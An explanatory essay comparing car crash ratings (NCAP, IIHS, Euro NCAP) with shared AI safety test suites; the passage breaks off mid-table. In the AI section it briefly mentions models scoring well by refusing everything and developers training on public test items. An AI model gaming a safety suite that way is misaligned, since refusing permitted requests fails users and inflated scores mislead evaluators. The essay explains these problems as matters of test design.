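# Standardized Crash Tests, the 2012 Small Overlap Test, and Shared AI Safety Test Suites

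## What crash ratings and AI safety test suites are

A crash rating is a published grade for how well a car protects the people inside it. A testing organization runs a new car into a barrier at a fixed speed with a human-sized dummy full of sensors in the seat. It measures the forces on the dummy and the damage to the car, then converts the result into stars or a word such as "good" or "poor". Every car goes through the same crash, so a buyer can compare two similar cars without knowing any engineering. A shared AI safety test suite applies the same idea to AI models, the programs behind chatbots and similar products. Models from several developers get the same test prompts, and the same rules determine which responses count as unsafe. Car testers have published ratings since 1979, which gives them a longer record to learn from than shared AI suites, which are only a few years old.

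### Legal minimums and published ratings

A government can crash-test cars to keep bad ones off the market, or to show buyers which ones are better. Legal standards serve the first purpose. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, sets these standards. The statute behind its work defines a motor vehicle safety standard as "a minimum standard" for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. For frontal crashes, the relevant standard is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*, which caps the forces and accelerations on a dummy in a test crash and prescribes restraint equipment. A car either passes or fails, so a buyer can't tell from a pass alone whether it barely met the limits or came in well under them.

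Consumer ratings are public grades, and no manufacturer has to earn a good one. Besides the legal standards, NHTSA runs a rating program called the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) describes it as "a consumer information program, not a compliance program". In the mid-2000s a car earned five stars in the frontal test if the dummy readings implied a combined chance of serious head or chest injury of 10 percent or less, but a car with no stars could stay on sale.

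*The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*, a Motherboard article, recounts how Jack Gillis, a young NHTSA employee, ran focus groups around 1980 after car executives told him that safety does not sell. He found that people ignored safety in the showroom because they assumed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were equally safe. Both assumptions were wrong. A rating can correct only the second, but doing so proved quite useful.

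Legal tests and rating tests can look identical from outside. For almost thirty years the American rating test was close to the legal test run at 35 mph instead of 30, which added about 36 percent to the crash energy because energy grows with the square of speed. According to *Frontal New Car Assessment Program* (2005), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the legal test with a belted, average-size male dummy was to rise to 35 mph in stages between September 2007 and September 2011. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, told NHTSA that this would make the rating tests irrelevant. NHTSA kept the 35 mph rating test, pending more research. The campaigners had a point about the speed, since a rating adds little if every legal car does equally well in it. But even at the same speed, a rating can separate cars that barely pass from cars that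 pass easily, as long as such differences still exist.

### Who runs the ratings

Congress gave NHTSA the job of informing car buyers in a 1972 law, and the agency set up NCAP in 1978 and began frontal crash tests for it in 1979. Joan Claybrook, who headed NHTSA at the time, explained the program's design forty years later in a speech published by NRSPP, an Australian road-safety partnership. Her account is a personal recollection, and she speaks highly of the program. She recalled wanting a tougher legal test, which she could not have because the airbag rule, with its 30 mph crash, had come out only in 1977 after ten years of controversy. Two of her engineers suggested crashing cars at 35 mph and publishing the results instead.

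A conversation with Pete Estes, the president of General Motors, convinced Claybrook. He admitted that GM checked its cars against the 30 mph standard at 31 mph, which meant the legal minimum had become its design target. She had assumed that manufacturers left a margin of 4 or 5 mph because no two cars come off the line quite the same.

The new program had no budget, so Claybrook paid for it with enforcement money. NHTSA ran its legal compliance crashes at 35 mph. A car that met the limits at that speed passed the legal test and got a rating result from the same crash. If a car exceeded them, NHTSA ran a second crash at 30 mph to check whether it was legal. Gillis turned the results into a 68-page booklet, *The Car Book*, and when Claybrook offered it free on a national television show, 450,000 viewers asked for a copy. Her successor continued the tests but stopped publishing the booklet,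 and Gillis left the agency to publish it privately. The five-star scale was not introduced until the 1990s.

Insurers run the second American program. Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, and it opened its own crash laboratory in Virginia in 1992. It began rating cars in 1995 with what it now calls the moderate overlap test, in which 40 percent of a car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier with a crushable aluminum honeycomb face at 40 mph. *Who we are*, by IIHS, reports that about half of the vehicles earned marginal or poor ratings at first. IIHS (2025) explains that it chose this test because frontal crashes are the most common type of fatal crash, and NHTSA already covered full-width crashes but not partial-width ones, which put different demands on a car.

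Europe's program grew out of a dispute over the legally required crash test. In *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, David Ward describes the European test of the time as a crash into a solid wall at 50 km/h (31 mph) that limited how far the steering wheel could move but did not require instrumented dummies. A committee of national research laboratories had proposed a better test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits a deformable barrier at 56 km/h. Under pressure from carmakers, the European Commission postponed that test in favor of an easier one. The European Parliament voted to restore the researchers' version, which applied to new models from October 1998.

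Euro NCAP, the European rating program, published its first results in February 1997. It used the researchers' barrier at 64 km/h (40 mph), with about 31 percent more energy than the coming legal test. One of the first cars tested, the Rover 100, collapsed completely. Ward is not a neutral source, since Motherboard credits him with creating Euro NCAP. *Euro NCAP crash tests*, from the AA, a British motoring organization and founding member, also attributes the launch to slow progress on regulation. In both Europe and the United States, people who could not get the legal test they wanted soon enough ran a harder one and published the scores.

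### How a car protects people in a frontal crash

When a car crashes at 35 mph, the driver is also moving at 35 mph, and how badly the driver is hurt depends mostly on the distance over which their body stops. The average deceleration is v²/2d, where v is the speed before the crash and d is the stopping distance. For example, if the car's front crushes by 60 centimeters and a belted driver stops over that distance, the average deceleration from 35 mph (15.6 meters per second) is about 21 times gravity, which a belted adult can often survive. An unbelted driver keeps moving after the car has stopped and hits the steering wheel or dashboard. If the body then stops from the same speed within 5 centimeters, the average is about 250 times gravity.

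The crush zone at the front of a modern car is designed to crumple in a crash, while the occupant compartment, or safety cage, behind it is designed to keep its shape. The most important parts of the crush zone are the frame rails, stiff beams that run lengthwise on either side of the engine. In a head-on crash they buckle and fold, and bending the steel absorbs most of the car's kinetic energy. Inside the compartment, the seat belt ties the driver to the car early in the crash, so that the body slows down with the car as the front crushes, and the airbag spreads the remaining load over the head and chest.

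Belts and airbags depend on the passenger compartment keeping its shape. If the structure pushes inward, the steering wheel and its airbag move out of position and the footwell closes on the driver's legs. Testers call this inward movement intrusion. The IIHS raters measure it at set points around the cabin, in addition to the dummy's sensor readings and movement, because a real driver may be taller than the dummy or sit further forward.

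Everything above assumes that the frame rails take part, which depends on where the car is struck. When the full width of the front hits a flat wall, both rails absorb energy. The structure crushes less and the car stops more abruptly, so the belts and airbags have to do more to protect the occupants. When only one side of the front hits, roughly half as much structure has to absorb the energy, so it crushes further and the damage may reach the occupant compartment. IIHS's *About our tests* explains that full-width tests are more demanding of belts and airbags, offset tests are more demanding of a car's structure, and neither gives a complete picture alone. A car could do well in one and badly in the other without either test being flawed.

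A crash closer to the corner may miss the rails altogether. According to IIHS, the main crush-zone structures are in the middle 50 percent of the front, which leaves little structure behind the outer quarter on each side. A 40 percent overlap covers that quarter and another 15 percent of the width, so it reaches the strong structure. A 25 percent overlap covers only the outer quarter, so the force goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the firewall (the panel between engine and cabin), and it can drive the wheel back into the footwell. The driver's body also moves forward and sideways at once, and some belts and airbags protect poorly against that motion. This kind of crash happens when a front corner hits a tree or a utility pole. IIHS began testing it in 2012, and most cars did poorly at first.

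### What an AI safety test suite consists of

The AI models discussed here are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text and that write responses to whatever users type. Some responses can do harm, such as by explaining how to make a poison or encouraging suicide when a user writes about it. A safety test suite is an organized way to measure how often a model gives harmful responses.

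The basic unit of a safety test suite is the item, usually a single prompt but sometimes a longer conversation or a task with files and software tools. Items are usually grouped by category of harm, such as weapons, self-harm or fraud, and a suite may hold thousands of them. An item is roughly like a test configuration for cars, because it fixes the conditions so that every model faces the same ones. The response is whatever the model produces. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. Operators who want to account for this run each item several times.

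A judge then decides whether each response broke the suite's safety rules. The judge may be a person with a rulebook or an automated judge, typically a second AI model with the rules in its instructions. People are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other on borderline cases. An automated judge can get through a hundred thousand responses overnight, but it also makes mistakes, some of them the same every time. Crash test measurements require less interpretation. A dummy's sensors record a force in the chest, and the argument is over where to set the limit, whereas a judge has to interpret a text.

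The usual score is the violation rate, the share of items on which the model's response breaks the rules. If a model's responses break the rules on 18 of a suite's 1,200 items, its rate is 1.5 percent, and lower is better. The rate depends on the items as well as the model. If the operator adds 300 harder items and the same model fails 60 of them, its rate rises to 78 out of 1,500, or 5.2 percent. Two models' rates are comparable only if both faced the same items, under the same settings, with the same judge. A model can also score zero by refusing everything, so some suites include harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process, and count refusals separately.

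Items can be public or hidden. Anyone can rerun a test with public items, dispute a particular prompt or catch a bad judgment, but a developer can also train a model on them, either deliberately or because the items ended up in the model's training text. Keeping items hidden from developers guards against this, but outsiders then have to trust the operator that the items are sensible and the scoring is fair. Many suites have a public practice set and a hidden set for scoring.

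Such a suite can work as a legal minimum or as a consumer rating, depending on how people use the score. If the operator publishes each model's rate and lets buyers draw their own conclusions, it is a rating. If a regulator or a large customer refuses any model above, say, 1 percent, the suite becomes a minimum standard, and every developer has a reason to aim for 0.9 percent. The Estes conversation is a warning of what can follow.

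A crash-rating program sets a common test, publishes comparable scores, and checks those scores against real crashes. Where the scores miss something, it adds a test and checks that the resulting fixes help beyond that test. It also revises its tests and ratings as cars improve. The operator of a shared AI safety test suite has the same jobs. How much the experience with cars helps depends on how each job went and on where AI models differ from cars.

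## Setting a common crash test and publishing comparable scores

To rate a car from a crash test, a testing organization has to set the conditions of the crash, choose a dummy and a set of measurements, decide which readings count as good or poor, and combine them into one grade. Each step involves judgment, and a different choice would sometimes give the same car a different grade. IIHS publishes its rules, so outsiders can follow every step. For the moderate overlap test, the rules fill five documents that share the title *Moderate Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation*: a crash protocol (2021), separate guidelines for rating injury measures (2014), structure (2017), and restraints and dummy movement (2007), and a short scheme for weighting the parts (2006). They cover the original version of the test, which IIHS ran until 2024 with a single dummy in the driver's seat.

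### Fixing the crash

The car has to hit the barrier at 40 mph, give or take 0.6 mph, with 40 percent of its width, give or take one percentage point. At those speeds, the fastest permitted run carries only about 6 percent more energy than the slowest. IIHS measures the car's width at its widest part, excluding the mirrors. A propulsion system pulls the car up to speed and releases it 25 centimeters before the barrier, which is a 145-ton block of steel and concrete with the honeycomb face attached to the front.

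Much of the protocol controls smaller things that could affect a result. IIHS switches off automatic braking and other crash-avoidance features, lowers the side windows, and keeps the test weight between 100 and 175 kilograms above the car's normal weight. Staff replace the gasoline with a purple-dyed solvent, which makes leaks easy to see. They also follow a written procedure for seating the dummy, because a driver who sits closer to the steering wheel meets the airbag sooner. Early versions of the protocol put the seat in the middle of its track at its lowest height, and later versions used a positioning procedure from the University of Michigan. By 2021 the protocol was in its nineteenth version. Most of the changes were trivial, but because of the seating change, two cars with the same grade from different decades did not go through quite the same test.

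IIHS buys its test cars from dealers, which stops manufacturers from supplying specially prepared ones. However, it also accepts some tests that manufacturers run themselves.

### From dummy readings to grades

The dummy in the driver's seat is a Hybrid III, which represents a man of average size, and its sensors record 32 measures. A dummy can't be injured, so the testers need some way of translating a force or an acceleration into the chance that a person would have been hurt. For the head they mainly use the head injury criterion, or HIC, which combines how hard the head decelerates with how long this lasts:

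HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g) and time is in seconds. The calculation uses the stretch of the crash that gives the highest value, and IIHS limits that stretch to 15 milliseconds, hence the name HIC-15. A head that slows at a steady 74 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 700. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by about 5.7.

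IIHS grades a HIC-15 of up to 560 as good, up to 700 as acceptable, up to 840 as marginal, and anything higher as poor. The limit in the American airbag regulation is also 700, which researchers have estimated corresponds to a 5 percent risk of severe head injury. IIHS set the other two cutoffs at 80 and 120 percent of that value. A margin below the legal limit makes sense, but there is no biological reason for good to end at 560 rather than 500. For a steady 15-millisecond deceleration, the three cutoffs correspond to about 67, 74 and 79 g, so only about 12 g separates the top of the good range from the bottom of the poor range.

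The same rating can stand for quite different risks in different parts of the body. For the chest, the line between acceptable and marginal is 60 millimeters of compression, which corresponds to a 45 percent risk of at least a serious injury if the airbag compresses the chest and 70 percent if the seat belt does. "Serious" is one step below "severe" on the scale doctors use, but these risks are still much larger than 5 percent. The evidence for some limits is also thin. For chest acceleration, IIHS discusses experiments from around 1970 in which a stunt performer dove from as high as 17 meters onto foam cushions. It concedes that the measure has limited meaning, but keeps it because it isn't an unreasonable requirement for a car.

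Each body region gets the grade of its worst reading, so a gentle head impact can't offset a dangerous neck force. IIHS can also lower the head grade by one level if the head strikes something hard at more than 70 g.

IIHS gives two other grades to account for drivers who differ from the dummy. For structure, it measures how far seven points in front of the driver have moved and how much the door opening has shrunk. The grade is usually the one that most of these measurements fall into, but it can't be more than one level above the worst of them. For restraints and dummy movement, engineers study the high-speed film. IIHS describes some dummies as "lucky", meaning they slid past the airbag or flailed out of the window and happened to record low forces. If a door opens during the crash, the car normally gets a poor grade for restraints and movement, whatever forces the dummy recorded.

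### Working one truck through the demerit system

Every car starts with zero demerits, and IIHS adds some for each component rated below good. A total of 0 to 3 gives an overall rating of good, 4 to 9 acceptable, 10 to 15 marginal, and 16 or more poor. The last column below shows the demerits for a Ford F-150 pickup that IIHS crashed in 2001.

| Component | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor | 2001 Ford F-150 |
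|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | Poor: 10 |
| Head and neck | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 | Poor: 20 |
| Chest | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 | Good: 0 |
| Left leg and foot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Acceptable: 1 |
| Right leg and foot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Marginal: 2 |
| Restraints and dummy movement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Poor: 4 |
| **Total** | | | | | **37: Poor** |

The readings come from IIHS's *2000 Ford F-150* page. The dummy's HIC-15 was 711, just above the 700 cutoff, which is marginal. But the force stretching the neck reached 4.9 kilonewtons, and anything above 4.0 is poor, so the head and neck grade is poor. The chest compressed by 28 millimeters, well within the 50 allowed for a good grade. The force along the left shin bone was 5.9 kilonewtons, in the acceptable band of 4 to 6. The right leg's tibia index, which combines bending and compression of the shin, was 1.17, in the marginal band of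 1.0 to 1.2.

The truck's other ratings were worse than its leg rating. The footwell moved between 31 and 44 centimeters toward the driver, and the steering wheel rose 29 centimeters. The airbag deployed too late, so the dummy's head went through it and hit the steering wheel. The structure and restraints were both rated poor. The truck's total score of 37 was more than twice the threshold for an overall poor rating. Even with a perfect head and neck score, the other components would have added up to 17, which is also poor.

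The points reflect opinions about which injuries matter most. A poor head or chest grade adds 20 demerits, enough to decide the overall rating by itself, because these injuries kill people. Two poor leg grades add only 8 together, so a car can severely injure both of the driver's lower legs and still be rated acceptable overall. A high force on the thigh bone is an exception, and IIHS weights it like a structural failure because it can break the hip socket. IIHS gives other leg injuries less weight because they are rarely fatal, though its own guidelines note that heel fractures often leave lasting impairment. Someone who cared more about disability could reasonably weight the legs more heavily, which would change how some cars rank.

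A vehicle's rating can change when IIHS changes its own scoring. The updated moderate overlap test adds a dummy in the back seat, and by early 2024 nearly 90 vehicles had ratings in it. IIHS (2024) then adopted a new scoring method, which changed the overall ratings of 13 vehicles, or about one in seven. Automotive Fleet's *IIHS crash test rating criteria update leads to rating changes on 13 vehicles* reports that five went up and eight went down. The scoring rules include a cutoff for the height of the shoulder belt, which IIHS loosened by 10 millimeters.

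### Where comparisons stop

Frontal ratings are comparable only between cars of similar weight. The barrier doesn't move, so the energy in the test depends on the weight of the car that hits it, and each car is in effect crashing into a copy of itself. Suppose a 2,700-pound car and a 5,000-pound SUV meet head-on, each going 40 mph, and lock together. By conservation of momentum, the wreck continues at about 12 mph in the SUV's direction. The SUV's occupants go through a change in speed of about 28 mph, and the car's occupants about 52 mph. Both vehicles may have earned a good rating in a test where the change was about 40 mph. IIHS warns readers about this and adds that the heavier of two vehicles with equal frontal ratings usually protects people better. Its side ratings don't have this problem because a moving barrier of fixed weight and speed hits every car.

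One car usually stands for a whole model, and sometimes for a related model as well. IIHS's *Moderate overlap front* page for the 2007 Hyundai Accent, for example, covers a design shared with the Kia Rio. Related models can also differ in size and weight. The programmer Dan Luu points out in *How do cars do in out-of-sample crash testing?* that the Kia Stinger's ratings came from a crash of the Genesis G70, which is six inches shorter and, in its basic version, about 500 pounds lighter than a fully equipped Stinger.

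Versions of a single model can also differ in how well they protect occupants. In the harder small overlap test, the crew-cab version of a later F-150 kept its passenger compartment intact. The smaller SuperCab lacked bars that push the front wheels outward, and its pedals moved up to 13 inches toward the driver. Gardner Business Media's *Ford F-150 Super Cab Scores Poorly in IIHS Safety Test* notes that IIHS tested the SuperCab only after the trade paper Automotive News pointed out the missing bars.

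IIHS also doesn't always run the crash itself. Ford conducted the moderate overlap test behind the rating in IIHS's *2024 Ford F-150*. The truck earned good grades everywhere except for an acceptable right leg, which gives it one demerit, compared with 37 for the 2001 truck. Accepting a manufacturer's results saves the testers money but gives up some of the protection that comes from buying a random car off a dealer's lot.

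The remaining problem is chance variation between crashes. IIHS rarely crashes two copies of the same car, but when it does, the results can differ by a surprising amount. In 2013 it ran the small overlap test twice on the Dodge Dart because the cameras inside the car lost power during the first run. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front* page, the driver's door stayed shut in the first test, although one of its hinges tore away. In the second test, both hinges tore off the frame and the door opened. The lower hinge pillar, at the front edge of the door, moved inward 21 centimeters in one crash and 35 in the other. HIC-15 was 84 and then 185, but both are so far below 560 that the difference doesn't matter.

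IIHS averaged the results and lowered the Dart's restraints grade to marginal. *NCAP 5-Star Crash Test/Rollover Ratings*, a page on the CarComplaints website, lists the overall rating as acceptable. Without the camera failure, IIHS would have run only one test, and the public would probably not have learned that the door could open.

The 2001 Hyundai Elantra's head readings varied more in the moderate overlap test. IIHS's *Moderate overlap front* page for that car describes three crashes. After the first, Hyundai asked for a retest because the lower leg readings were different from those in its own tests. The second crash gave somewhat better leg readings, but the airbag deployed after 76 milliseconds, when 30 is typical. Hyundai found nothing wrong with the sensors and suggested that the late airbag was a fluke, so IIHS crashed a third car. Its airbag was also late, at 64 milliseconds. The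 head readings (HIC-15) in the three crashes were 547, 921 and 702. On that measure alone, the car would rate good in the first crash, poor in the second and marginal in the third, two points from acceptable.

The differences between the Elantras were far too large to come from the permitted variation in speed. The likelier cause is the car itself, where an airbag sensor or a hinge close to its limit can work in one crash and fail in the next. Under its structure guidelines, IIHS averages repeat tests of the same model unless a measurement falls in bands two or more grades apart. In that case it uses the worse result, because such a gap may mean that the design isn't robust. This rule is sensible, but it only helps when there are repeat tests. With one crash per model, a one-grade difference that depends on a single reading near a cutoff is weak evidence that one car is safer. A gap between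 good and poor is much stronger evidence when most of the measurements point the same way, as they did for the 2001 F-150.

### Whether buyers respond

Ratings are supposed to work by changing what people buy. One of the few direct studies of this followed the first small overlap results, which IIHS published on August 14, 2012. Only two of the 11 cars earned a good rating, including the Volvo S60, which had the strongest structure. About two weeks later, IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino had interviewers call Volvo's American dealers. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Business* (Cicchino, 2012) reports answers from 206 of the 314 dealerships. About half said that more customers were asking about the S60, and 68 percent said that at least one customer had mentioned the recent crash tests. Among the 158 dealers that supplied figures, S60 sales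 rose 41 percent, from 267 in the week before the release to 376 in the week after.

That figure looks less impressive next to the four weeks of sales that 156 of the dealers supplied. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Week in 2012 | S60 sales | All Volvo sales | S60 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 to August 4 | 317 | 1,046 | 30% |
| August 5 to 11 (before the release) | 261 | 798 | 33% |
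| August 12 to 18 (release on August 14) | 329 | 822 | 40% |
| August 19 to 25 (after the release) | 369 | 944 | 39% |

The week before the release was the worst of the four for the S60, so almost any later week would have looked like an improvement. The rise is about 16 percent when measured from the first week. That figure may slightly understate the rise, since the first week includes the end of July, when dealers often push to meet monthly targets. Comparing the average of the two weeks before the release with the average of the two weeks after it gives a rise of about 21 percent.

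The S60's share of Volvo sales is the more convincing evidence, because a slow week affects all models. The share rose from roughly 31 percent in the two weeks before to just under 40 percent in the two weeks after, and the crash test is the obvious candidate for the cause. But total Volvo sales fell slightly, from 1,844 to 1,766, and sales of the other models fell by 16 percent, so some of the extra S60 buyers may otherwise have bought a different Volvo.

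The survey also looked at a very favorable case. Volvo is known for safety, the S60 stood out in the results, and the dealers who answered had an interest in good news about their cars. IIHS, which paid for the study, has an interest in showing that its ratings matter. Cicchino acknowledges that sales vary from week to week and that the period was short. The study had no data from the brands that did badly, so it can't show whether they lost customers. The study is reasonable evidence that a widely reported result can shift some purchases for a couple of weeks, but the 41 percent is not a good estimate of how many.

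### Why publication moves manufacturers anyway

Losing even a small share of buyers can give a manufacturer reason to act. If a company sells 500,000 of a truck each year at a profit of $3,000 each, and a poor rating drives away one buyer in 50, it loses $30 million a year. A rating also usually lasts until the next redesign, which may be years away. The F-150's poor rating applied to every model year from 1997 to 2003. It therefore makes sense for manufacturers to prepare for the test while designing the car, before anyone knows how buyers will react.

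Most people who heard about the F-150's poor rating saw it in the news in June 2001 and never looked up a demerit score. The Los Angeles Times' *F-150, Ram Get Poor Rating in Insurance Tests of Large Pickups* described photographs of a destroyed F-150 cab next to a Toyota Tundra whose doors still worked. The F-150 had been the top-selling vehicle in North America for 19 years. In FleetOwner's *Ford F-150, Dodge Ram Deemed Dangerous by Insurance Group* (2001), Ford said that other tests had shown the truck to be "outstanding", and DaimlerChrysler, whose Dodge Ram had also done badly, said that no single test reflects real-world safety. DaimlerChrysler had a point, but the replies suggest that both companies expected people to pay attention to the rating.

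The small overlap results in 2012 got even more attention. Cicchino cites an estimated audience of 204 million for 2,550 broadcasts, a figure that must count many people more than once. Rivals, journalists and dealers all follow such coverage, and a competitor with a better grade can advertise it. IIHS says that progress accelerated after it introduced its Top Safety Pick awards in 2005, which combine several ratings into one label. IIHS is judging its own program here, but manufacturers' behavior supports its claim. Hyundai asked for a retest over leg readings, and manufacturers pay for the car when IIHS runs a test at their request.

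Claims Journal's *IIHS: Ford Ranks at Top as Safest Full-Size Pickup* (2016) reports that Ford changed the SuperCab after its bad result in 2015 and won the top rating the following year. General Motors had been running advertisements that questioned the strength of the F-150's aluminum body, including one in which people threatened by a bear preferred a steel cage, so Ford had a competitor to think about as well as safety-minded customers.

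## Checking scores against real crashes and finding what the tests miss

Ford's changes to the SuperCab earned it a better grade, but a better grade is only useful if people in better-graded cars die less often on real roads. Researchers can check this with field data, the records of real crashes and injuries. The same records show which crashes still kill people in top-graded cars, and so where a program might need another test, but they are easier to misread for this purpose.

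### Why raw death rates mislead

Comparing models by deaths per registered car doesn't show whether crash-test ratings predict real deaths, because the death rate also depends on who drives each model and how. Congress had told NHTSA to find out whether its ratings predicted real deaths, and Kahane (1994), *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, explains this problem. Among cars from model years 1985 to 1987, the Volvo 740 and 760 had 60 deaths per million registered cars per year, and the Chevrolet Corvette had 520. It's very unlikely that a Corvette is nearly nine times as dangerous in a crash. The 740 and the Corvette weigh about the same, but different people buy them and drive them differently.

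IIHS had tried to account for this by predicting each model's death rate from the size of the car and the age and sex of its drivers. Kahane compared the actual rates with these predictions, using an index where 100 means as many deaths as predicted. The adjustment reduced the ratio between the worst and best models only from about 9 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The Chevrolet Celebrity scored 76 as a station wagon, 106 as a four-door sedan and 160 as a two-door. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car with different badges, but scored 95 and 70. Age and sex evidently leave out a lot of what makes a driver likely to crash.

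IIHS still publishes driver death rates, which, unlike its front crash ratings, can be compared across size classes (Carrier Management, 2026). But the rates depend on the driver as well as the car. According to IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines*, inexperienced drivers may choose cheaper cars, and people with several jobs may drive more miles.

### Comparing two cars in the same crash

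Kahane solved this by studying only head-on collisions between two cars. When a Volvo and a Corvette hit each other, both drivers are in essentially the same crash, whichever of them was speeding. Who survives depends mainly on the cars' weights, the drivers' age and sex, and how well each car protects its driver. Kahane could estimate the effects of weight, age and sex from past collisions, and treat any consistent difference in survival that remained as a difference in protection.

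These effects are large. In fatal collisions between 3,000-pound cars driven by 20-year-old men and 2,500-pound cars driven by 50-year-old women, with everyone wearing a seat belt, Kahane's formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women. Without this correction, a comparison of two cars would mostly reflect who was driving them and how heavy they were.

The collisions came from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), NHTSA's census of fatal crashes. Kahane used only crashes in which both drivers wore seat belts, because the NCAP dummies wear them. Few Americans buckled up before states began passing belt laws in the mid-1980s, which is one reason earlier attempts had little success. He also had to match each car to one that NHTSA had crash-tested, either the same model or a near-identical sister model, whose design hadn't changed since the test. That left 396 two-car collisions.

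One of his comparisons used the chest reading from the NCAP test. In 125 of the collisions, one car had a reading of 56 g or less and the other a higher reading. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Chest reading in the NCAP test | Driver deaths | Deaths expected from weight, age and sex | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 g or less | 74 | 77.6 | 0.95 |
| More than 56 g | 80 | 68.2 | 1.17 |

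The deaths add up to more than 125 because both drivers died in some of the collisions. The raw counts suggest that drivers in the better-scoring cars were only about 8 percent less likely to die. But those drivers were in lighter cars, or were older or otherwise more vulnerable, so more of them would be expected to die. Correcting for this by dividing 0.95 by 1.17 gives 0.81, or a risk about 19 percent lower.

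Kahane repeated the comparison with other measurements. The better cars had a 14 percent lower risk when judged by the head reading, 20 percent lower when judged by the load on the thigh bones, and 26 percent lower when judged by a composite of all the readings. He put the advantage of a good score over a poor one at roughly 15 to 25 percent in cars of equal weight.

These figures probably overstate the effect a little. Kahane chose 56 g because it produced the largest difference between the groups in a sample of about 120 collisions. He also evaluated the composite on the same crashes he had used to tune its weights. But many other cutoffs gave statistically significant differences too. On a stricter set of 310 collisions, the composite's weights were still close to the best he could have chosen. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, although the exact percentage is uncertain.

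The thigh result is odd because leg injuries alone rarely kill anyone. Kahane did not fully understand it, but he noted that well-designed cars tend to do well on every reading. A measurement can predict deaths without measuring what kills people, because careful manufacturers do well on it. This kind of prediction may be fragile. If a manufacturer softened the lower dashboard just to reduce the thigh reading, the score would improve, but the risk of death might hardly change.

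An NCAP crash resembles two nearly identical cars meeting squarely at a closing speed of about 70 mph, with an average-size man at each wheel. Most of the real collisions in FARS differed from this in some way, but the scores still predicted who was more likely to die.

But Kahane found no significant difference in risk between cars with exceptionally good scores and those with average ones. The scores identified bad cars but would have been little help to a buyer choosing between a very good car and an average one. The scores were also unreliable for any single model, since some cars with poor scores could have had an average or better safety record.

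From model years 1979–82 to 1987–91, the share of cars with a poor composite score fell from 49 to 9 percent, and belted drivers' risk of dying in a head-on collision fell by 24 percent. Kahane warned against giving NCAP all the credit, because the federal rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts was changing cars during the same period.

### Whether the IIHS ratings predict deaths

Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, did a similar study of the moderate overlap ratings, using 12 years of FARS records, according to IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004). When a good-rated vehicle and a poor-rated one of a similar type met head-on, the odds of death were about 74 percent lower for the driver of the good one, after corrections for weight, age, sex and other factors. When the better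 vehicle was rated only acceptable or marginal, its driver's advantage over the driver of the poor-rated one was smaller, at about 45 percent.

The confidence limits around the 74 percent drop in odds run from 28 to 91 percent, so the advantage could be modest or very large. IIHS told the public that drivers of good-rated vehicles were "about 74 percent less likely to die", but a 74 percent drop in odds means a smaller drop in the chance of death when death is common, as it is in a database of fatal crashes. If half of the drivers in the poor-rated vehicles died, their odds of death would be 1 to 1. Odds 74 percent lower would be 0.26 to 1, or a 21 percent chance of dying. The chance of death would then be 59 percent lower, which is still a large reduction.

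Farmer's other comparisons gave weaker results. In all two-vehicle crashes between similar vehicles rated good and poor, not just head-on ones, the odds were 34 percent lower for the good-rated vehicle, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A weaker result makes sense, because a frontal rating is a poor guide to how a car performs when another vehicle hits it in the side. Deaths per registered vehicle were generally lower for good-rated vehicles than for poor ones, but vehicles rated acceptable or marginal didn't always fall in between. That measure was likely to be noisy, given Kahane's findings about Volvos and Corvettes.

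The 74 percent is much higher than Kahane's 15 to 25 percent. Farmer compared the two ends of a four-step scale, while Kahane usually compared the worst fifth or so of cars with most of the others. The offset test also puts more strain on a car's structure, and many cars of the 1990s had weak structures. The lower limit of Farmer's estimate isn't far from Kahane's figures, so the two studies may not disagree much. IIHS was evaluating its own ratings, but European researchers found something similar. Drivers of cars with four stars from Euro NCAP, which used a similar offset test, were about 30 percent less likely to suffer severe injuries than drivers of one-star cars.

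Head-on collisions allow a fair comparison because each involves two drivers. The method therefore can't be used when a car hits a tree, and it isn't much use when a car runs under a truck. To see whether cars protect people in those crashes, researchers had to look at individual deaths.

### Deaths and injuries in well-rated cars

By the mid-2000s, the ratings were less useful for choosing a car. Of the model year 2000 vehicles NHTSA tested, 17 percent earned five stars for the driver. By 2007, 68 percent did, and nearly all the rest earned four. The share of tested vehicles with a good moderate overlap rating rose from about 25 percent to almost 90 percent. People were still dying in these vehicles, and in 2009 IIHS and NHTSA both published studies of the remaining crashes.

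IIHS researchers Brumbelow and Zuby based their study on case files from 2000 to 2006 in the Crashworthiness Data System (CDS), a national sample of crashes that NHTSA investigates in detail (Zuby 2009, *Full Frontal Crashes*). CDS covers far fewer crashes than FARS, which records every fatal crash in little detail, but CDS files include photographs, injury records and measurements of the damage.

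The researchers selected 116 drivers and front passengers who died or were seriously injured while wearing seat belts. All of them were in vehicles with a good moderate overlap rating, and all but one of the vehicles had four or five stars from NHTSA. The researchers then sorted the crashes by pattern of damage.

| Type of crash | Share of the 116 people | What happened to them and their vehicles |
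|---|---|---|
| Full width, as in the NHTSA test | 6% | Nobody died, and there was little or no intrusion |
| Moderate overlap, as in the IIHS test | 24% | About half had substantial intrusion, at much higher speeds than the test |
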